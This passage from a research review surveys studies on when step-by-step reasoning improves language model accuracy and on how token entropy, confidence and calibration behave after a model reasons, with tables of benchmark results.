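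| Probability and length of the answer | Remove both statistically from the probe's scores | Lu: the judgement direction still transfers better |
| The model's own verdict | Test on answers where verdict and truth conflict | Lu: the correctness direction usually fails |

Lu also shuffled the labels and substituted random directions, and neither control reproduced the result. None of these studies applied all the controls to a single probe.

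Passing them all would show that the activations contain information about truth. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that calling this information the model's belief about its own answer requires more evidence. They re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states by predicting labels that researchers had computed from those states. Classifiers given only the input embeddings matched or beat the models, so the task did not require access to the hidden states. When Singh et al. trained the labelling probe on randomly shuffled labels, which broke its link with the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

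Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, and the model must represent something about its own first-order processing, such as "this answer was a guess". A linear probe can't show that the second condition is met, because the researcher trains the probe and the model may never use the direction the probe finds.

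## When does step-by-step reasoning make answers more accurate?

Writing out its reasoning helps a model most on problems that need several calculations in a row. It helps much less with recalling facts or reading a passage, and on some tasks it lowers accuracy. The effect also depends on whether the extra reasoning comes from a prompt, from special training or from letting the model reason for longer.

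### Why written steps can help

Most language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. If a question needs more consecutive steps than those layers can carry out, the model can't work out the answer in one pass. Writing out the steps gets around this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to later passes.

Suppose a shop receives 17 boxes of 12 pens, sells 58 pens and splits the rest equally between two shelves. How many pens are on each shelf? A model that must reply with the number only has to get through all three calculations inside the network before it writes the first digit. A model that shows its working can write:

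$$17\times 12=204,\qquad 204-58=146,\qquad 146\div 2=73$$

By the second calculation, 204 is already in the text and the network has only one subtraction left to do. But mistakes stay in the text too, so if the first result is 194, correct arithmetic from there leads to 68 instead of 78.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

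The advantage of writing grows with the number of steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three models the same questions under two conditions. One prompt asked for a direct answer and allowed only 32 tokens on most benchmarks, while the other asked for reasoning and allowed 2,048. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K:

| Calculation steps in the problem | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, written steps |
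|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but MATH, a harder benchmark, showed the same pattern. Direct accuracy fell from 45.5% on its shortest problems to 15.4% on its longest, while accuracy with written steps stayed above 82%. On GSM8K, the gap was about as large when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

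Writing out steps also gives the model more computation, regardless of what the steps contain, and Kurtulush's design can't separate the effect of the computation from that of the content. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* comes closer by testing meaningless text. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer, and the filler raised accuracy from 45% to 51%. So extra computation can help by itself, but this 6-point gain is small next to the 54 to 68 points that Kurtulush found with real steps, though on different models and problems.

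Step-by-step reasoning seems to improve accuracy mostly by helping models carry out a solution, not plan it. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) had models first write a plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a conventional program to execute. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the improvement. Working through it helped much more, and having the program execute it worked best in most cases.

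### Prompts, reasoning models and budgets

Three interventions go by the name of "reasoning":

- Prompting an ordinary model. The model stays the same, and the prompt adds an instruction such as "Think step by step."
- Using a reasoning model. This can mean a separately trained model, or a model with a switch that turns its reasoning mode on and off.
- Enlarging the budget. The model already reasons, and a higher effort setting or token limit lets it reason for longer.

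Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helps ordinary models more than reasoning models. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times per condition. "Think step by step" raised the average accuracy of ordinary models by 4.4 to 13.5 points compared with a demand for a direct answer. It raised the accuracy of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by only about 3 points, and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a 6.7-point gain for GPT-4.1 mini, an ordinary model, on the same benchmark.

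Average accuracy doesn't show some of the errors that step-by-step prompting introduces. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points with the step-by-step prompt, so reasoning caused occasional errors on questions the model otherwise answered reliably. Many of the ordinary models also reasoned briefly without being prompted to, so measuring the gain against a forced direct answer overstates how much accuracy a user would gain by adding the step-by-step instruction.

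Training a model to reason may mostly teach it when to use steps it could already perform. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adjusted a base model's activations at selected moments, using signals taken from a reasoning model. For reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap with the base model on average. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on four of six benchmarks. Both kinds were right 96–99% of the time when an answer contained no detectable error in its steps, so the reasoning models' advantage came from making fewer errors or recovering from them.

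Comparisons between separately trained models can mislead because the models differ in more than reasoning. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), such comparisons suggested that reasoning badly harmed a score for conversational behaviour, but switching reasoning on and off in 11 models produced no significant harm in any. Switching reasoning off does not always work fully, however. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that it worked less well on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones, and that a step-by-step prompt often brought back visible reasoning while the switch was off.

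### Gains by type of task

In the broadest study of this question so far, Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons of reasoning with direct answering from 110 papers published in 2024. Chain-of-thought prompting added 14.2 points on average in symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, average performance was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

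Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on the math benchmark GSM8K, but barely helped on commonsense and reading questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the response contained an equals sign. Even the small gains elsewhere may overstate the benefit of reasoning, since it uses more computation than answering directly. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining several answers.

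Kurtulush's newer experiment agrees on mathematics and MMLU, where reasoning added only 2.4 to 4.6 points. In programming, reasoning before answering raised the 32B Qwen model's score by 23.2 points but lowered the 7B model's by 28.7. Kurtulush does not explain the drop.

All of the evidence above concerns prompts for ordinary models. Five studies compare reasoning modes within the same model: *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), *AstroAlertBench* (2026), *BrainBench* (2026), *PerSo* (2026) and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

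| Task | Model | Change with reasoning on, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning in a law-school admission test | Claude Opus 4 | +3.9 | *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* |
| Reading comprehension in the same test | Claude Opus 4 | +0.2 | *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* |
| Classifying astronomical images and data | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5-397B | +7 to +12 | *AstroAlertBench* |
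| Commonsense riddles | GPT-5.4 | +3.3 | *BrainBench* |
| Commonsense riddles | Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.0 | *BrainBench* |
| Identifying a person's beliefs during persuasion | Qwen3.5-397B | −1.5 | *PerSo* |
| Identifying a person's intentions during persuasion | Qwen3.5-35B | −7.3 | *PerSo* |
| Predicting an individual's survey answers | Several open models | 2 or less, either way | *Synthetic Personalities* |

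The astronomy result doesn't fit the rule that reasoning helps only with mathematics and logic. It also varied by model. Reasoning made no clear difference to the accuracy of the 35B version of Qwen3.5 and lowered that of the 4B version. The gain on riddles was modest overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 33.3 points on questions about social intent and lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

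Reasoning can also make answers less accurate when they depend on something hard to put into words. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists inferring the grammar of an artificial language, describing faces and learning rules with exceptions. The same can happen when a task involves working with individual letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off when the prompt contained one example, and reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks where its answers were already nearly all correct.

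A longer chain can't supply information that the model never had. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual tasks, such as counting objects in a crowded image. The models failed to get the relevant details out of the images, and more reasoning helped little. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting improved accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all, at 31 times the cost.

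Longer reasoning also doesn't reliably improve factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. Turning reasoning on could help, but most models did not consistently improve when allowed to reason for longer. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. Some models gave more wrong answers, mainly because they stopped saying "I don't know". For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors on one benchmark were on questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort.

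### When the reasoning gets longer

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer by suppressing the marker that ends the reasoning and inserting the word "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. This method comes from *s1* (2025), which had already reported that the accuracy gains from longer reasoning eventually flatten out. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), only on mathematics problems.

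Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The smallest model normally used 385 reasoning tokens per GSM8K problem and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Dividing the same 16,000 tokens among several independent chains and taking the most common answer instead raised accuracy by about 10 points over normal reasoning.

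They attribute the rise and fall to the spread of answers. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers and measured their entropy, which on GSM8K grew from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew to about 6,100 tokens. To show how spread could first help and then hurt, they treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow one bell curve, and the reward for an answer follows another. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves and $V$ is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

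$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{e^{-d^2/(2V)}}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more spread in its answers at first makes it right more often. The expected reward peaks when $V$, which grows with the spread, reaches $d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the typical answer and the right one. Beyond that point, the answers are too spread out and the expected reward falls. If the typical answer is already close, any increase in spread lowers the expected reward.

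A model that gets 87% right instead of 82% is more accurate, whatever the cause, so their conclusion that the early gains are an illusion goes too far. The formula also assumes that answers lie on a line and near misses earn partial credit. Answers to mathematics problems don't work that way, so the formula shows only that accuracy can rise and fall for this reason. And a model that receives "Wait" repeatedly is probably in a situation its training didn't cover, which could itself make its answers worse.

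Accuracy can also fall as reasoning gets longer when the model itself decides when to stop. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this happens in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability as distractors, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning and 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. They also let models choose their own reasoning length, sampled five responses per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer.

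In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues saw no such decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the forced models had done badly. Distraction may therefore be a more realistic danger than long reasoning alone. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) supports this with tests of 38 models on 60 economics exam tasks. Reasoning models were more accurate overall, but an irrelevant detail in the question hurt them at least as much as it hurt the other models.

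Studies that compare naturally long and short chains are harder to interpret. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong answers come with longer reasoning, probably because the questions are harder. Comparing responses to the same question removes that problem. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the longest response was on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. But a response may be long because the model made an early mistake and kept searching, in which case stopping it sooner wouldn't have helped.

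A more direct test is to ask for the answer at successive points in one chain. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this for six open reasoning models. By the end of the chain, their average accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its highest value. The loss was 1.8 points on the MATH problems and 17.0 on GPQA. Stopping earlier would probably gain at most this much, because the best stopping point is known only afterwards and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

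A higher effort setting often helps the strongest models of 2026. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) measures how much of the variation in results a model can predict ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect). The score rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra between the lowest and highest settings, but barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a pre-registered test of scientific judgement on 66 tasks, found steep gains for the Claude 5.5 models and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's own figures for an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% while using about 2.5 times as many tokens.

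These tests leave the model free to stop, so they don't contradict the results with forced reasoning. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with the same finding. That finding is about problems of a given difficulty, which may explain why it seems at odds with these tests. A stronger model may need fewer steps for the same problem and still benefit from a large reasoning budget on problems that a weaker model can't solve at any length.

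## What does token entropy measure after a model has reasoned?

After a model has written out its reasoning, the entropy at its answer token mostly measures how strongly that reasoning favors one answer. The entropy can be close to zero even when the answer is wrong, or when the model would reach a different answer on the next attempt.

### Why the entropy falls

Call the question $x$, the written reasoning $R$ and the final answer $A$. A model that reasons first draws a chain at random and then draws an answer that depends on the chain. Its overall distribution over answers is therefore an average over all the chains it might have written:

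$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid r,x)$$

The mutual information between answer and reasoning, $I(A;R\mid x)$, is the average of $\ln\frac{p(a\mid r,x)}{p(a\mid x)}$, which measures how much more probable a chain makes the answer that follows it. Splitting the logarithm turns this average into $H(A\mid x)-H(A\mid R,x)$, so

$$H(A\mid x)=I(A;R\mid x)+H(A\mid R,x)$$

The left side is the entropy over answers when the model starts afresh each time, which sampled-answer entropy estimates. For one-token answers, the last term is the average entropy of the answer token given a finished chain. Mutual information is never negative, so this average is no higher than the entropy over answers. The gap between them equals the mutual information, which is the average amount by which knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer.

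Suppose 60% of a model's chains lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and each chain gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. At the answer token, the entropy is

$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01\approx 0.06\text{ nats}$$

Across many samples, A appears with probability $0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.01=0.598$, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. The difference between this and the answer token's entropy after a single chain is 0.62 nats, or 92% of the total, and equals the mutual information between the chain and the answer. Sampling the chain resolves this part of the uncertainty, so the answer token's entropy no longer includes it.

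The model shows 99% confidence in either case, but it is right about 60% of the time if A is the correct answer and about 40% of the time if B is. Within this question, the token probability can't separate right attempts from wrong ones. It can still separate them across questions if chains on hard questions tend to end less decisively.

Both quantities in the identity describe a model that reasons. A direct prompt produces a different distribution over answers, so the identity doesn't imply that the same model would be less certain when answering directly. For example, a model could be 99% sure of A when it answers at once but split 60 to 40 between two answers when it reasons. Only experiments can show whether reasoning lowers entropy compared with direct answering, and they mostly find that it does. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports substantially lower token entropy with step-by-step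 prompts than with standard ones on tasks with a fixed set of answers.

The identity also doesn't include the correct answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses the same mutual information to score how useful a reasoning chain is, but it computes the entropy over the tokens of the known correct answer, which isn't available when the model is in use.

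### Confidence with and without reasoning

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU. They used two prompts, one asking for only the letter of an option and the other for at least three steps of reasoning followed by the letter. With both prompts, they recorded the probability of the chosen letter.

Every model became more confident after reasoning. On average, the models were still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but their confidence in wrong answers rose by more. Confidence increased in nearly every subject, including history and moral disputes, where reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it.

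The effect on calibration depended on the model. The last two columns below cover only questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning.

| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, reasoning | ECE, direct (same option) | ECE, reasoning (same option) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
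| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, reasoning raised ECE in five of the seven models and lowered it in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, probably because their accuracy improved by more than their confidence did. On questions where reasoning didn't change the chosen option, accuracy stays the same, so any change in ECE comes from confidence alone. ECE on those questions rose in all seven models, though by only 0.02 in the two GPT models and Gemma.

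Reasoning therefore makes an answer's token probability too high, and a gain in accuracy sometimes hides this. The probability rises more for wrong answers, but some of this difference may come from the upper limit of the scale. Right answers start closer to 1, and a probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, while one of 0.70 can rise by up to 0.30. Fu and colleagues also don't report AUROC or a similar measure, so their results show that calibration got worse, but not whether right and wrong answers became harder to tell apart.

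Two of their examples complicate the link between reasoning and confidence. In one, a model had to name the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning listed bradycardia as a symptom, but it then chose bradycardia, which was correct. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than without the reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted the answer. In the other, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with 99% or more after correct reasoning. Differences between very high probabilities can therefore still carry a little information about correctness.

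### When the reasoning already contains the answer

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its main metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how quickly errors disappear as one discards the least confident answers. A PRR of 0 means the order is no better than random, and 1 means every error is discarded before any correct answer. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-VL-8B when answers are ranked by entropy averaged over the answer tokens. The "prompted" columns show results with a step-by-step prompt, and the "trained" columns show results for a reasoning model from the same family.

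| Benchmark | Accuracy: direct / prompted / trained | PRR, direct | PRR, prompted | PRR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% / 76.2% / 77.2% | 0.735 | 0.205 | 0.086 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% / 52.1% / 56.0% | 0.510 | 0.174 | 0.065 |
| Expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) | 38.1% / 46.0% / 56.6% | 0.479 | 0.376 | 0.403 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% / 70.4% / 80.3% | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |

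Step-by-step prompts made this ranking worse in all 16 combinations of four ordinary models and four benchmarks. The size of the drop varied widely. Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 0.297 to 0.192 on OK-VQA, while Qwen3-VL-32B's fell from 0.683 to 0.016 on pet breeds.

Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason lowered its accuracy on pet breeds and OK-VQA, so the losses there are unlikely to be because the remaining mistakes were harder. Calibration also worsened, though less uniformly, with the ECE of the answer's probability rising in 13 of the 16 combinations.

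Welch and colleagues call the cause implicit answer conditioning. As the reasoning converges on a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict, whether or not it is right. The answer's probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning above it. In the identity, the last term is close to zero because the chain holds nearly all the information about the answer.

When chains of thought on MathVista were cut off at successive points, the probability of the model's eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. An equal rise can't by itself worsen the ranking of answers by confidence, so something unrelated to correctness must raise the probability of some answers more than others.

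Models gave their final answer a higher probability when the chain of thought had mentioned it more often, even when only wrong answers were counted. Chain length doesn't explain the increase, since longer chains came with lower confidence.

A correlation with mentions could arise because a confident model repeats its answer, so they also edited the chains directly. They took Qwen3-VL-8B's finished chains, replaced every exact occurrence of the final answer with a mask token, and recomputed that answer's probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Accuracy stayed the same because the answers were unchanged. The table gives PRR for chains that contained the final answer.

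| Reasoning in view | OK-VQA, answer probability | OK-VQA, answer entropy | MathVista, answer probability | MathVista, answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| Intact | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.115 | 0.075 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.200 | 0.264 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | 0.137 | −0.032 | 0.010 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer where it appeared in the reasoning restored nearly all the ranking quality that the answer's probability had lost, and over half of what its entropy had lost. This is good evidence that visible mentions of the answer cause much of the loss on short factual questions.

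The mathematics result is weaker than the paper's description of "similar trends" suggests. Masking recovered about a fifth of the loss for probability and two-fifths for entropy. A chain can determine an answer without stating it, since "17 + 4" leaves little doubt about the next number. Masking numbers also breaks the calculation, as the harm from random masking shows. Implicit answer conditioning may well be the main cause in mathematics too, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

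Text-only models also restate their answers before the final line. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, removed the marked final answer from a model's chains, fed the chains back and asked for the answer again. A distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 75.5% of the time on GSM8K. Its accuracy fell to 41.2% when they also deleted the last sentence and every earlier restatement of the correct answer. Some of that drop comes from losing real calculation in the last sentence, so copying a restated answer accounts for at most 34 points.

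Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason and answer over several rounds on 200 MathVista questions, with all its earlier text in view. After one round, the log-probability of its answers rose almost to zero, which means a probability near 1.

Agreement among sampled answers mostly escaped the damage in these experiments, as the identity would lead one to expect.

### Falling entropy along the chain

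If the doubt has gone by the time the model writes its answer, it may still be visible earlier. Researchers use "entropy along the chain" for two different measurements:

- Next-token entropy, which they read at every position of the reasoning. It costs nothing extra and covers all doubt about wording.
- Answer entropy by step. They stop the chain after each step, sample a few completions and measure the spread of the final answers. It costs more but concerns only the answer.

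Studies report that next-token entropy during reasoning reflects some of the uncertainty missing from the final answer. *ERR+* (2026) found that the running average of token entropy fell more sharply in correct mathematical reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of vision-language models, found that entropy in the chain was a better guide to correctness than entropy at the answer, which had collapsed. Chain entropy still missed some errors. On one benchmark, 11 of 34 false positives came from quick chains with lower entropy than the typical correct chain, as did 14 of 129 on another.

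The best-tested claim concerns answer entropy by step. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, wrote one chain per problem with Qwen2.5-7B and sampled five completions after each step. A chain counts as monotone if the answer entropy $H_k$ never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next:

$$H_{k+1}\le H_k+0.01\quad\text{for every step }k$$

On GSM8K, monotone chains were right 93.2% of the time and non-monotone chains 81.7%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. The total drop in entropy from start to finish had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06), though Zhao measured this on only 300 problems. Zhao concluded that the shape of the decline matters rather than its size.

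One of the robustness checks is less informative than it looks. Results didn't change for any tolerance up to 0.10 nats, but they couldn't have changed if all five completions gave a readable answer. Five samples can split in only seven ways, and the closest two of the resulting entropies are 0.105 nats apart.

Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes worse calibrated deeper into the chain, with expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence formula gave all 300 first steps scores between 0.802 and 0.818, and the model was right 63% of the time, so the first-step ECE is roughly the difference between a nearly constant confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.63. Only longer chains reach the eighth step, and they probably belong to harder problems. The rise in ECE could therefore reflect lower accuracy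 on those problems, without any change in the confidence signal.

In September 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* repeated the test under a preregistered plan, with four models on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. The table shows the accuracy advantage of monotone chains, in percentage points, and the rank correlation between the total entropy drop and correctness.

| Model | Monotone advantage, GSM8K | Monotone advantage, MATH-500 | Correlation of total drop, GSM8K | Correlation of total drop, MATH-500 |
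|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.6 | +27.5 | −0.02 | +0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | +20.7 | +7.5 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +21.9 | +21.9 | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | too few chains | too few chains | +0.46 | +0.38 |

The advantage of monotone chains held up in all three ordinary models. The claim that the size of the drop doesn't matter held only for Qwen and Mistral on GSM8K. The original study had tested that claim only for Qwen on GSM8K.

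The yes-or-no test did not work for the distilled reasoning model, because only 17 of its 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of its 500 on MATH-500 were monotone. Entropy has more chances to rise in longer chains, and many of this model's chains also reached the 600-token limit.

The number of entropy rises predicts errors better than whether any occurred. The count predicted errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with correlations from −0.11 to −0.34. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy was 88.8% with no rises, 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. The size of the largest rise added little predictive value.

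The answer entropy at the last step, a simpler measure, ranked answers better than the monotone test in all eight combinations and better than the count of rises in seven. Part of this advantage is circular, because the study used the same last five samples to choose the model's answer by majority and to compute the final entropy. When it scored the chain's own answer instead, on 100 MATH-500 problems, the AUROC of final entropy dropped from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC of the count of rises stayed at 0.660.

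This seems to conflict with the vision-language results, where entropy at the end of the reasoning had become nearly useless. However, the reproduction's "last step" was usually not the end of the chain. When a finished chain left nothing more to complete, the last usable measurement was the previous one. This happened in 65 of a sample of 67 finished chains, so the final entropy left out the part that states the answer. Doubt may therefore still be measurable just before the model names its answer, as implicit answer conditioning would predict.

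The other 33 chains in that sample had hit the token limit. Unfinished chains are likely to be both uncertain and wrong, so they could have produced the correlation between total drop and correctness. To test this, the study raised the token limit for Qwen on MATH-500. The share of unfinished chains fell from 36% to 3.2%, and the correlation got stronger.

### Chain length

Wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning, so any signal that changes with length will appear to detect errors. Token entropy changes with length. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared only correct chains for the same problem and found that average token entropy was 0.03 to 0.07 higher in the longer chains than in the shortest on three competition benchmarks. A comparison of right and wrong chains must therefore control for length to show that token entropy reflects correctness.

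Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, applied such a control to DeepConf, a popular method for choosing among sampled chains. DeepConf scores how sharply each next-token distribution peaks, by averaging over the 20 most probable tokens:

$$c_t=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\ln p_t^{(j)}$$

When one token dominates, the other 19 tokens have tiny probabilities, so $c_t$ is high. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the chain's score.

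The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 500 problems, with 16 chains per problem. It compared correct and incorrect chains for the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems would not affect the result.

| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chain length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf's score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

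After controlling for length, no measurable signal remains. Length affects the score partly for a statistical reason. A longer chain has more chances for a dip in confidence, so its lowest value tends to be lower. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly cancel this effect if confidence varied randomly from token to token, but it drifts slowly. Within single MATH-500 chains, the score fell by 0.74 as the chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which keeps their values but removes the drift.

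Confidence fluctuated more from one token to the next in wrong chains, and a score based on these fluctuations still weakly separated right chains from wrong ones after the effect of length was removed (AUROC about 0.55). Combining the score with length didn't rank the chains any better than length alone. Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered within about 50 tokens. These dips looked the same in right and wrong chains but were more frequent in wrong ones. On MATH-500, wrong chains had 6.7 such words per thousand tokens, and right chains had 5.8.

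These results come from one very small model, and only 31 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong chains to compare. DeepConf reported its gains on much larger models and harder problems, where the method may detect more than chain length.

Answer entropy by step predicted accuracy better under a similar control. In six of the eight combinations in the reproduction, monotone chains were still more accurate after an adjustment for the number of steps, with partial correlations of 0.11 to 0.27. But each problem had only one chain, so the comparison is between different problems, and difficulty could still explain part of the result. Zhao partly addressed this by adjusting for both length and agreement among three independent answers, and monotone chains still had more than twice the odds of being right. None of these studies compared monotone and other chains for the same problem, which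 would be a better test.

### Stock phrases

Token entropy also includes doubt about phrasing. A model that is certain of the next number may still hesitate between "So", "Thus" and a line break. Papamichalis and Ruane separate the two by making a list of connectives and formatting tokens. If $s$ is the total probability of the tokens on the list, the entropy at a position divides exactly into three parts:

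$$H=H_b(s)+s\,H_{\text{phrase}}+(1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

The term $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a stock phrase comes next. The other two terms are the uncertainty about which phrase it is, if one comes next, and about which other token comes next if not.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of writing a connective next, with four equally likely options, and a 50% chance of writing one particular content word. The entropy is $0.69+0.5\times1.39+0=1.39$ nats. At another position, the model has a 98% chance of writing a number, with two equally likely options, and a 2% chance of writing one particular connective. The entropy there is $0.10+0+0.98\times0.69=0.78$ nats. The first position has much higher entropy, although only the second involves any uncertainty about the calculation.

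In reasoning models, high token entropy often comes mostly from stock phrasing. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, stock phrasing accounted for most of the entropy at 41% of the positions in the top fifth by total entropy. The share was 21% for the general-purpose model of the same size and family, and 0 to 3% for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Ranking positions by content entropy instead keeps about 60% of the distilled model's top fifth.

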